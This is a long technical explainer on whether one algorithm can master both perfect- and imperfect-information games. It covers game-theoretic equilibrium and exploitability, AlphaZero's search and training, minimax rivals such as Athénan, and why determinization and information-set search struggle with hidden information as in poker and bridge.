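# Can one algorithm master both perfect- and imperfect-information games? From AlphaZero to general game-playing agents

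## Perfect and imperfect information, and what one algorithm would have to do

Researchers have written game-playing programs since the 1950s and used them to measure progress in artificial intelligence. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide, sorts these games into two kinds. In a game of perfect information, such as chess, Go or checkers, every player can see the full state of the game. In a game of imperfect information, such as poker or the board game Stratego, some players know things that others do not. For decades researchers built programs for the two kinds on different principles, and a program that could beat the best human players at Go could not play poker. Several groups have since tried to design a single algorithm for both. To judge how well they have done, we need some terms from game theory and some care about what "a single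 algorithm" means.

### Two kinds of game

Someone who takes over a half-finished game of chess can play on knowing only the position on the board, whose turn it is, and a few facts such as castling rights. The opponent sees the same board, and the opponent's earlier plans don't affect what the best move is now.

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is the two-player form of poker that has served as the main test for programs. In the competition format that *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes, each player has 20,000 chips. In an example hand, Ann, the dealer, must put 50 chips into the pot before play starts (the small blind), and Ben must put in 100 (the big blind). Each then receives two private cards. Ann raises to 300 and Ben calls, matching her bet, so the pot holds 600. Three cards go face up on the table, then a fourth, then a fifth, with a round of betting after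 each. Neither player bets again until the last card is out, when Ben bets 600. Ann can fold and give up the pot, or call and compare hands.

Ann can see seven cards, which leaves 990 pairs that Ben might hold, some of which beat her. Whether she should call depends on which of those pairs Ben would bet with. That in turn depends on what he thinks Ann might hold, given that she raised at the start. What Ann can see at the table is therefore not enough to settle her decision, because it also depends on what each player would have done with other cards.

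Perfect- and imperfect-information games can be similar in size. Moravčík and colleagues put Go at about 10^170 decision points and heads-up no-limit hold'em at more than 10^160. Board games can also be of either kind. Martin Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, compares ordinary chess with two variants, one where players cannot see enemy pieces on certain squares and one where both players move at the same time. Both variants have imperfect information, the second because neither player knows the other's move when choosing.

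### Policies, equilibrium and exploitability

An information state is everything one player has seen and done so far. It groups all the situations that player cannot tell apart. When Ben makes his last bet, Ann's information state covers 990 situations, one for each two-card hand he might hold. In chess, every information state covers only one situation. A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, is a rule giving the probability of each move at each information state. Ann must use the same probabilities in all 990 situations because she cannot know which one she is in.

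A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss, so their payoffs add up to zero. Two-player poker is zero-sum, and so is chess if a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest familiar game in which the probabilities of a player's moves matter. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to someone who always chooses paper. Uneven mixing loses less, but some opponent can still exploit it. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, an opponent who always plays paper wins r − s per round on average, one who always plays scissors wins p − r, and one who always plays rock wins s − p. These averages add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero, which happens only when r, p and s are each one third. For example, someone who plays rock half the time and the other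 two a quarter each loses 0.25 per round on average to an opponent who always plays paper.

When both players choose with equal probabilities, neither can do better by changing. This makes the pair of policies a Nash equilibrium: a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The exploitability of a policy is how much it loses, on average, to the opponent that answers it best, compared with what an equilibrium policy would get. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the half-rock mixture has 0.25 and the even mixture has 0. For a pair of policies π₁ and π₂, Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2023), in *Student of Games*, average the two players' best answers:

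Exploitability(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ max u₁(π₁′, π₂) + max u₂(π₁, π₂′) ]

Here u₁ and u₂ are the players' average payoffs, and each maximum is taken over every policy π′ that the player could switch to.

In poker, players randomize by sometimes bluffing. Suppose Ann's hand beats all of Ben's bluffs and loses to all of his strong hands. She must pay 600 to win the 1,200 in the pot, so calling breaks even if Ben is bluffing one time in three. If he never bluffs, she can fold every time, and his strong hands win only the 600 that was there before he bet. If he bluffs more than a third of the time, she can call every time and profit. Ann, in turn, must call about half the time to stop Ben from bluffing with every weak hand. So the right way to play a weak hand depends on how the same player plays strong ones, and chess has nothing like this. Schmid notes that in perfect-information games, at least one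 optimal policy never randomizes.

A learner that can only represent fixed choices cannot solve a game that requires randomizing, however long it trains. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the example of matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. At each of the four possible outcomes, the loser would do better by switching sides, and these four switches form a loop. A program that can only learn a fixed choice goes round that loop for as long as it trains. Its learning curve may look flat the whole time, which an engineer could easily mistake for convergence.

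### Why the guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games

An equilibrium policy is worth having in a two-player zero-sum game because it cannot lose on average. Let v be the first player's average payoff in an equilibrium. The second player is already playing a best response, so no change of policy can earn that player more than −v. Since the payoffs add up to zero, no change by the second player can push the first below v either. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 adds that v is the same in every equilibrium and is the most that the first player can secure against a worst-case opponent. One seat may be better than the other, but players who alternate seats average at least v in one and −v in the other, so they at least break even on average, though bad cards can still make them lose on a given evening.

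The guarantee is purely defensive. The even mixture in rock-paper-scissors only ties on average against someone who always plays rock. In larger games an equilibrium player can win when opponents make mistakes, but it does not adjust its play to exploit them.

All of this requires that whatever helps one player hurts the other by the same amount. The stag hunt, another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, lacks this property. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. If both choose stag they get 4 each, and if both choose hare they get 3 each. If only one chooses stag, that hunter gets 1 and the other gets 3. Both choosing stag and both choosing hare are equilibria. But a player following the stag equilibrium who meets a player following the hare equilibrium gets 1, which is less than in either equilibrium.

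The guarantee fails with more than two players, even if the game is zero-sum. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) turns the stag hunt into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a bystander who makes no moves and receives minus the sum of the hunters' payoffs, and the same problem remains. Brown and Sandholm (2019) give a more natural example, in which several players each pick a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from one another. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many of them, so players who each work one out separately will probably not end up evenly spaced.

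Equilibrium methods can still play well with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker without a theoretical guarantee. But the theory no longer provides a target in these games, so a program can be judged only by whether it wins. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues therefore restricted their algorithm, Student of Games, to two-player zero-sum games.

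### Elo and big blinds

Exploitability is the natural measure for a program that aims at equilibrium, but it is hard to use on its own. Computing it exactly means finding the best possible opponent, which takes a pass through the entire game and is infeasible for full-size chess or poker. It can also miss large differences in strength. Schmid points out that a strong chess program that loses only to one clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns. So researchers also play programs against each other.

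For chess and Go they report the results as Elo ratings, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. If two players have ratings r₁ and r₂, the first player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

with a draw counting as half a win. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should score 76 points in 100 games. A lead of 400 points gives 91. Only differences carry meaning. The zero point is arbitrary, and ratings from two separate tournaments are not comparable. A single number per player also cannot express a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, chose other ranking methods for that reason.

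Poker researchers instead measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, abbreviated mbb/g or mbb/h. With a big blind of 100 chips, 1 mbb/g is a tenth of a chip per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g, the average of 1,000 when paying the big blind and 500 when paying the small one. Professionals regard 50 mbb/g as a sizable margin. Researchers use the same unit for exploitability, which is a player's average loss per hand to the worst possible opponent.

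Luck dominates poker results in small samples. Moravčík and colleagues' program DeepStack lost 515 mbb/g in actual chips to the most successful of the professionals who finished 3,000 hands. After a statistical correction for lucky cards, DeepStack was estimated to have won by 70 mbb/g, with a margin of error of 119. Poker results deserve little weight without such a correction or a very large number of hands.

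Even a precise head-to-head result can miss large differences in how exploitable two players are. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player will tie on average with a player who nearly always chooses rock, although the second is easy to beat. Moravčík and colleagues report a similar result in poker. Two leading programs, Slumbot and Act1, finished within 20 mbb/g of each other in direct play, yet a test that searches for weaknesses showed Act1 to be 1,300 mbb/g less exploitable.

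### Two research traditions

The programs that mastered perfect-information games look ahead through possible moves and estimate how good the resulting positions are. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s already worked this way, and it improved its estimates by playing against itself. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined a huge search with an evaluation that experts had built by hand. AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, replaced the handmade evaluation with neural networks.

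Poker programs grew out of game theory. Their designers computed an approximate equilibrium for the whole game, usually a simplified version of it, before play began, and the program then looked up its moves. By 2015 this approach had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, in which every bet has a fixed size. Programs did not beat professionals at the no-limit game until 2016 and 2017, when DeepStack and Libratus added search during play. Poker programs had by then borrowed search from chess, but no program from either tradition could play the other's games.

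### Three kinds of generality

People mean at least three things by a general game-playing algorithm, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

In the most modest sense, one algorithm is a single method that its designers retrain for each game. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, is the standard example. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), apart from one adjustment for the typical number of legal moves. They trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that learned chess cannot play Go. The evidence for this kind of generality is strong play against the best existing program in each game, with few changes between games. The more hand-tuning each new game takes, the weaker the case. The choice of games also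 matters, and all three of AlphaZero's have perfect information.

A bigger claim is that one method is both sound and strong on both kinds of game. Sound means that its play approaches equilibrium as computation grows and its estimation errors shrink. Showing this takes a proof, along with measurements in games small enough for researchers to compute exploitability exactly. Strong means that it can compete with the best specialists in full-size games, as measured in Elo for chess or Go and in big blinds for poker. Researchers have to test both properties, because a sound method may be too slow to play Go well, and a method that wins at poker may have a weakness that no opponent has found yet. Student of Games was the first serious candidate tested for both, and it too needed separate training for each game.

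In the remaining sense, which researchers call general game playing, one agent plays a game it has not seen before, given only its rules and without days of retraining. The evidence has to come from games that the designers held back during development, preferably many of them, since a few could resemble the training games by accident. Li and colleagues test their search methods on more than 400 environments, including held-out games and artificially generated ones. Time limits matter because an agent with a few seconds per move cannot learn a game the way AlphaZero does. The choice of opponents also matters, because an agent may beat every other general program at an unfamiliar card game and still lose badly to someone who has studied how it plays.

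## How AlphaZero learns and searches

AlphaZero combines a policy-value network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, plus a value that estimates the game's final result. The search uses these outputs to look ahead, and its results become training data for the network.

### One move, step by step

The search begins with a tree that contains only the current position. AlphaZero then runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move during training. Each simulation walks down the tree, adds one new position at the bottom and carries that position's value back up. For each move a from position s, the tree stores a visit count N(s,a), an average value Q(s,a) and the network's prior probability P(s,a).

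On the way down, a formula called PUCT ("predictor" plus "upper confidence bounds applied to trees") picks the moves. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give it in full, with the constants AlphaZero uses for board games. In each position the program follows the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

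where N(s) is the number of visits to all moves from s together, and c = 1.25 + ln((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652). The factor c barely moves at first. It is 1.25 at the start, 1.29 after 800 visits and about 3.1 after 100,000. Q runs from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so the first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high prior and few visits.

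Suppose a player has two legal moves, A and B, with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. After 25 simulations A has 21 visits and an average of 0.50, while B has 4 visits and an average of 0.60. The scores are:

- A: 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 5/22 = 0.73
- B: 0.60 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 5/5 = 0.85

The next simulation therefore goes through B, although the network rated it the weaker move. Say that simulation runs into a strong reply and returns a value of 0.10. B's average falls to (4 × 0.60 + 0.10)/5 = 0.50, and the scores become:

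- A: 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 5.10/22 = 0.73
- B: 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 5.10/6 = 0.71

Now A is ahead again. If the two averages stayed equal, the visits would settle near 80 to 20, in proportion to the priors. By 800 visits both bonuses would have shrunk to about 0.05, so even a modest difference in the averages would decide where the simulations go.

When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds it to the tree and runs the network on it once. It sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to one. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result in place of the network's value. Earlier MCTS programs had no such network and played random moves to the end of the game to see who won.

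The backup step then updates every move on the path. Each move's new average is (N × Q + value)/(N + 1), and its visit count N goes up by one. A value of 0.7 for one player counts as 0.3 for the other, so each average is from the perspective of the player who makes that move.

In a match, AlphaZero plays the move its search visited most from the current position. Choosing the move with the highest average score would be riskier, since a move with four visits can have a high average by luck. A move gets hundreds of visits only if its score stays high as the search looks deeper.

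### The training loop

Training starts from random weights, and AlphaZero plays both sides of every game. It chooses moves in proportion to their visit counts instead of always taking the most visited one, and it adds random noise to the priors at the top of the tree so that it sometimes explores moves the network rates poorly. Each position in a finished game becomes a training example with two targets. One is π, the share of visits that each move received. The other is z, the result of the game, scored as −1, 0 or +1 for the player to move. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

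l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's value, here on the same scale from −1 to +1, and p(a) is its probability for move a. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's visits. If the network gave A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 but the visits split 40 to 60, it comes to 1.05, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.67 if the network had output 0.4 and 0.6. The last term discourages large weights, and its c is a small constant unrelated to the one in PUCT.

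The training loop improves play because a search that has examined hundreds of future positions usually picks better moves than the network does without searching. Training moves the network's predictions toward the search's choices, and the next search starts from better priors and values. No theorem guarantees that this keeps working with a neural network, so the evidence is empirical. The 2018 journal paper *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that independent training runs all reached similar strength.

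About 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generated the self-play games. In the 2017 version, Silver and colleagues trained the chess network for nine hours on 44 million games, and the program passed the level of Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours.

### The matches of 2017 and 2018

The team published preliminary results in December 2017 and fuller ones a year later.

| Game | Opponent | 2017 (100 games each) | 2018 |
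|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 28 won, 72 drawn, 0 lost | 155 won, 839 drawn, 6 lost |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | 90 won, 2 drawn, 8 lost | won 91.2% |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor | 60 won, 40 lost | won 61% |

The 2018 results deserve more weight than those from 2017. In 2017 every program had one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions, and it had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had examined. In 2018 each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. The team also added matches from common human openings and against a newer version of Stockfish, and AlphaZero won those too.

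Under the Elo formula, the 2018 chess score of 57% corresponds to a lead of only about 50 points, and the shogi result to at least 400. Strong chess programs draw most of their games with each other, which compresses the rating differences between them. In Go, AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 700,000 steps, the same number as AlphaZero, and not the version from AlphaGo Zero's longest run of 3.1 million steps.

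The hardware is also hard to compare, because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 44 CPU cores. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won the match when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

### What carried over between games

The three versions of AlphaZero used the same search, network architecture and settings, except that in 2018 the team varied the learning-rate schedule as well as the exploration noise between games. The team also stopped training on rotated and reflected boards, which had helped in Go, because chess and shogi lack those symmetries.

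AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game and a separate encoding of its board. For chess, the network's input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares and its output covers 4,672 conceivable moves. For Go, the input is 17 grids of 19 by 19 points and the output covers 362 moves, so a chess network cannot take a Go board as input. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) suggested in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement, that the method could potentially master any perfect-information game. Its results in three two-player board games without dice are decent evidence for that, but the sample is narrow.

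AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, does without most of the hand-supplied rules. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced these uses with a network that learns three functions. The first turns the observed board into a list of numbers called a hidden state, the second predicts the next hidden state after a given move, and the third outputs move probabilities and a value from a hidden state. A hidden state need not resemble a board, because training requires only accurate predictions of moves, values and rewards. The real game still supplies the legal moves for the current position, but inside the tree the search relies on the learned model alone. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a record across 57 Atari video games. According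 to the paper's footnote on poker, the method does not directly address imperfect-information games.

### Averages or minimax

Researchers still disagree about how to search, even in games where every player can see everything. In a two-player game without chance, a position's minimax value is the result it leads to if both sides play perfectly. Traditional chess programs estimate this value directly by looking ahead, evaluating the positions where the search stops, and giving each earlier position the value of its best continuation for the player to move. The standard way to do this efficiently is alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot affect the answer. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) classifies game programs by whether they pass back the best value, as alpha-beta search does, or an average, as Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) does.

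Minimax and averaging can give the same move very different values. Suppose a move allows ten replies, of which nine leave the player at 0.8 and one leaves the player at 0.1. Minimax values the move at 0.1, since the opponent will choose that reply. Averaging over one visit to each reply gives 0.73, which falls only as PUCT sends more simulations to the strong reply. But if the 0.1 is a mistake by the network, minimax passes the whole mistake up the tree. Silver and colleagues justified averaging on the grounds that a neural network's occasional large errors tend to cancel out over a big subtree.

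*Minimax Strikes Back* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2020) argues that once self-play has produced a strong evaluation, minimax may be a better search than AlphaZero's. Its program, Athénan, uses Unbounded Minimax. Each iteration starts at the current position and follows the best-looking move for each side until it reaches a position it has not expanded. It then evaluates all the positions one move further on and updates the values of the earlier positions by minimax. The search has no fixed depth and no exploration bonus. When time runs out, Athénan's "safe" variant plays the move that the search selected most often, much as AlphaZero does. An error that makes a move look too good tends to correct itself, because the search explores that move next. An error that makes a good move look bad is more dangerous, because the search may never return to it. The exploration bonus in PUCT, AlphaZero's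 selection rule, exists partly to prevent that.

Athénan also learns differently, using a network that predicts a value but no move probabilities. During training, a variant of its search called Descent follows each line to the end of the game, and the network learns the minimax value of every position in the search tree. AlphaZero learns only from positions that occurred in the game, and its value target is the final result. Athénan therefore gets far more training data from each game.

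The evidence for Athénan is substantial but comes from modest hardware. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave trained it on 11 by 11 Hex for 30 days alongside Polygames, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero's method. Athénan did much better against a former champion program, although Polygames had evaluated three times as many positions. They also tested their approach against Polygames networks for Breakthrough and two sizes of Othello board. These networks had each finished first or second in a 2020 tournament after training on 100 to 300 graphics processors. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave describe their method as competitive with the state of the art across several games.

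Athénan has since won 57 gold medals at the Computer Olympiad, a yearly tournament for game programs. *Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Minimax and Descent Minimax* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) describes it as "at least thirty times faster" than AlphaZero over training times practical for ordinary researchers. A month later, *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) put the advantage at up to 30 times, again only for reasonable computing power. None of these comparisons used close to AlphaZero's 5,000 TPUs.

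Cohen-Solal (2025), in *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games*, made the broadest comparison of the searches, testing them on 22 games with about 2,700 matches per program in each. Safe Unbounded Minimax had the best average at ten seconds per move and came first in 17 of the games. At one second per move it came first in all 22. But the MCTS versions had no learned priors, because Athénan's training does not produce any, and without priors PUCT loses the P term that steers most of its early simulations. The study shows, with networks from Athénan's own training, that minimax beats averaging when a program has only a value network. It cannot show how AlphaZero's full search would have done.

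Cohen-Solal's 2026 work on completeness addresses a flaw in basic Unbounded Minimax. Suppose the search has proved that one move leads to a draw, while another move that actually wins has an estimated value slightly below a draw. The algorithm keeps choosing the proven draw and never examines the win. A modification called completion marks each position whose exact result is known and stops the search from spending more iterations there. Cohen-Solal proved that with this change the algorithm finds a best strategy in finite time in any two-player game of perfect information without chance. Standard MCTS is guaranteed to do so only in the limit of infinite time. The guarantee has no practical use for chess from the opening position, where the search would take far too long, but completion also improved results in practice.

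Backgammon hides nothing from either player, but some definitions of perfect information exclude games of chance, as *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020), the original Athénan paper, notes. Expectiminimax, the usual extension of minimax to games with dice, gives a position before a roll the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026) built an unbounded version that samples one outcome each time the search reaches a roll but still backs up the weighted average.

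They tested it on eight games against a common opponent, on a scale where 100 means winning every match and −100 means losing every one. With ten seconds per move, it averaged 6.8, while the best MCTS version averaged −6.8. More than half of that gap came from Shogun, where it scored 19 and the MCTS version scored −48. In the tile game Azul, the MCTS version was ahead, 17 to 4. These MCTS programs again had a learned value and no priors.

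Minimax-style search also depends heavily on a good evaluation. In Cohen-Solal's 2026 tests on games for three or four players, MCTS with random playouts and no network did best in two of the eight games when no program could evaluate positions in batches. Cohen-Solal attributes this to training having produced poor evaluations for those two games. So the best search seems to depend on the game, the quality of the network and the time available, and AlphaZero's approach is one strong option among several.

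### Three assumptions

AlphaZero, MuZero and Athénan all rely on the same three assumptions about the games they play.

A position has the same value however it was reached. Cohen-Solal defines its minimax value entirely by what can happen from there on. Athénan stores values in a table indexed by position, so different sequences of moves that reach the same position share one entry. For this to work, a position has to include some history. In chess, AlphaZero's input records castling rights, how often the position has occurred and how many moves have passed without progress, because these affect which moves are legal or when the game is drawn. MuZero needed the last 100 boards to predict draws correctly. But both players can see all of this information, and none of it concerns what a player would have done in some other situation.

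A subgame, which is everything that can follow from a given position, can be solved alone. AlphaZero starts each search from the current board and ignores every branch that the game did not take. Athénan's completion goes further by never reconsidering a position's result once the search has proved it, whatever the search later finds elsewhere in the tree.

In a perfect-information game, a player needs only a single best move in each position. Minimax gives a position the value of its best continuation, and the visits in MCTS should concentrate on that continuation as the search grows. AlphaZero produces probabilities over moves, which it uses to explore during training and as training targets for the network, but in a match it plays the most visited move. If that move is the best one, an opponent gains nothing by knowing it in advance.

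All three hold in chess and Go, and all three fail in poker.

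## Why AlphaZero's search fails when information is hidden

A variant of rock-paper-scissors is enough to break all three assumptions. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses it to explain why AlphaZero's method does not carry over to games like poker.

### Rock-paper-scissors with double scissors

The usual rules apply, except that the winner gets two points instead of one if either player chose scissors. The first player's winnings are:

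| First player's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

A tree search needs the players to move in turn, so Brown and colleagues model the game with the second player moving after the first, without seeing the first player's move.

Suppose the first player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. On average, a second player who always plays rock wins 2s − p points per round, one who always plays paper wins r − 2s, and one who always plays scissors wins 2p − 2r. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy must keep all three at zero or below. This requires p ≤ r ≤ 2s ≤ p, so p, r and 2s are equal. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the equilibrium is 0.4 rock, 0.4 paper and 0.2 scissors. The even mixture that solves the ordinary game loses an average of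 a third of a point per round to someone who always plays rock.

Now let the first player choose a move by looking one step ahead, with perfect estimates of how each move turns out against an equilibrium opponent:

- Rock: 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = 0
- Paper: 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0
- Scissors: 0.4 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0

Every move is worth 0, so every mixture of moves is too, and the search cannot use these values to choose 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 over always playing rock. But a player who always plays rock loses 1 point per round to an opponent who always plays paper. AlphaZero's search would not find the right mixture either. When all the average values are equal, its visits settle in proportion to the network's priors, so it returns roughly the mixture those priors gave it.

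More accurate estimates cannot help, because these are already exact. The search fails because the position after rock has no single value. Suppose the first player keeps paper and scissors in their 2-to-1 ratio but plays rock 30% of the time. The best reply is then always scissors, so rock wins 2. If the first player plays rock 50% of the time, the best reply is always paper, so rock loses 1. As Brown and colleagues put it, the value of an action may depend on the probability that the player chooses it. To fix this, they searched over public belief states, which add those probabilities to the description of the position.

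Learning without search has similar trouble. Schmid and colleagues trained three standard reinforcement-learning methods on two toy versions of poker, Kuhn poker with three cards and Leduc poker with six. Two of the methods, tabular Q-learning and DQN, learn a value for each move and pick the highest. Both were exploitable for about 250 mbb/h in Kuhn, and for about 1,300 and 900 respectively in Leduc. The third, A2C, adjusts move probabilities directly. At best it got down to 52 in Kuhn and 78 in Leduc, which is much better but still some way from equilibrium for such small games.

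### Determinization and strategy fusion

The simplest way to use a chess-style search in a card game is to guess the hidden cards. The program deals the unseen cards at random, consistent with everything it has observed, and searches that deal as if all hands were face up. It repeats this for many deals and plays the move with the best average result. Researchers call this determinization, or Perfect Information Monte Carlo search.

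Perfect information Monte Carlo sampling has worked very well in some games. Matthew Ginsberg's bridge program GIB, introduced in 1998, used it to reach roughly the level of human experts by 2001. Earlier bridge programs had been, in Ginsberg's words, "hopelessly weak". But a 1998 critique by Ian Frank and David Basin, which used bridge as its case study, identified two kinds of error that remain however many deals the program samples. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) illustrates each with a small game tree.

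Frank and Basin called one of the errors strategy fusion. It happens when a search picks a different plan for each hidden situation, although the player cannot tell the situations apart and must use the same plan in all of them. *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) gives a one-player example. The player can take a sure reward of half a point or go on to a choice between two doors. One door wins a point and the other loses a point, and a hidden coin toss has decided which. Going on is worth 0 on average, so the player should take the half point. A determinized search picks the left door when it samples heads and the right door when it samples tails. Because it wins in both samples, it values going on at a full point and rejects the sure reward.

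The same error can make a program too pessimistic, because the search also lets the opponent see everything. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) adds a fourth option to rock-paper-scissors, which lets the first player leave and lose 0.6. Leaving is a mistake, because choosing the three usual moves with equal probability loses nothing on average. But in a determinized search, the second player sees the first player's move and beats it, so every move appears to lose 1 and the program leaves.

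In poker, a determinized search assigns no value to bluffing, because the opponent in every sampled deal can see the program's cards. It also assigns no value to gathering information, because every card is already known in each sample. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook calls the method "averaging over clairvoyance" for this reason, and Ginsberg noticed the same gaps in GIB's play.

Long and colleagues point out that strategy fusion leads to a bad move only if there is a better safe option to pass up. If the safe option in the two-door game lost one point, the program would still overrate the doors, but choosing one would be correct.

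When it does matter, extra computing time may not help. Arjonilla and colleagues tested determinization on a 4 by 4 version of Dark Chess, in which players see enemy pieces only where they could capture them. A program with 100 seconds won about 45% of its games against a copy with one second. They then built a version that reasons properly about hidden information for the first few moves and guesses only after that. With the same 100 seconds, it won 65% when the guessing started at the second move and 80% when it started at the third.

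### Non-locality

The other error Frank and Basin identified, non-locality, comes from searching only the part of the game that lies ahead. That is enough in a perfect-information game. When information is hidden, the best move can depend on branches that were not played, because the moves an opponent rejected are evidence about what the opponent knows.

Long and colleagues give an example that amounts to the following game. A coin lands heads or tails, and only the first player sees it. The first player can stop the game, which wins a point on heads and loses a point on tails, or pass. After a pass, the second player guesses the coin, winning a point if right and losing a point if wrong. A sensible first player stops on heads and passes on tails, so the second player can infer tails from the pass. A determinized search that starts from the second player's turn samples heads and tails equally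 often and therefore rates both guesses equally. If it guesses at random, the first player wins half a point per game on average, instead of the 0 expected with correct play.

If stopping instead won on tails and lost on heads, the second player should guess heads after a pass. The best move reverses even though the part of the game that the second player searches is unchanged.

Ann faces this problem when Ben bets 600 on the last card. If she samples his 990 possible hands equally often, she includes many that he would have checked or folded at the start. A better program would weight each hand by how likely Ben is to have played it this way, and programs for poker, Skat (a German card game) and Scrabble make inferences of this kind. But the weights depend on Ben's policy, and a good policy for Ben depends on what Ann does. Even perfect weights are not enough, because in the double-scissors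 game, if the second player knows that the first is mixing with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, every reply is worth 0 and the second player again has no reason to mix correctly.

Both errors lead to worse play in bridge. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) tested determinization on a large set of bridge problems with known solutions. Determinization solved 66% of them. The paper's method, payoff-reduction minimaxing, was designed to address both errors. It solved over 95% and revealed five mistakes in the expert text that the problems came from.

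### Information-set search

Cowling and colleagues' answer to strategy fusion was information-set MCTS. An information set is the group of situations that an information state covers. Determinization builds a separate tree for each guess about the hidden information, but information-set MCTS builds a single tree whose nodes are information sets. Each simulation goes as follows:

1. Sample one possible arrangement of the hidden information.
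2. Walk down the shared tree with the usual selection rule, using only the moves that are legal in that arrangement.
3. Add a node, play the game out to the end, and update the averages along the path.

Because every sample updates the same averages, the search can no longer choose one door for heads and another for tails. In the two-door game, both doors average 0, so the program correctly takes the half point.

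Cowling and colleagues had to change the selection rule because an opponent's move may be legal in only some of the samples. A move that is legal in one sample out of 100 would have very few visits compared with its parent node, so the exploration bonus would keep sending simulations to it. They therefore replaced the parent's visit count with the number of times the move was available. They also built a version with a separate tree for each player to handle opponent moves that are only partly visible.

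The results depended on the game. In *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation*, a board game with concealed pieces similar to Stratego, information-set search beat determinization by a wide margin as the Dark side and by about four percentage points as Light. It also beat determinization at a form of four-in-a-row in which players cannot see each other's pieces. In the Chinese card game Dou Di Zhu, the two methods were about equal. Part of the gain came from one shared tree growing deeper than many small ones.

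Information-set MCTS does not fix non-locality. In the coin game, its tree still begins at the second player's turn and its samples are half heads and half tails, so both guesses appear equally good. Cowling and colleagues assumed that all hidden arrangements were equally likely and did not cover inference from the opponent's moves. Bitan and Kraus (2017), in *Combining Prediction of Human Decisions with ISMCTS in Imperfect Information Games*, attribute the weakness to the fact that the best payoffs in these games can't be worked out one subgame at a time. The usual guarantees for search therefore do not apply. Information-set MCTS may also not fully remove strategy fusion. Arjonilla and colleagues note that the search decides where to explore using estimates that fusion has already distorted, so fusion is not guaranteed to disappear entirely.

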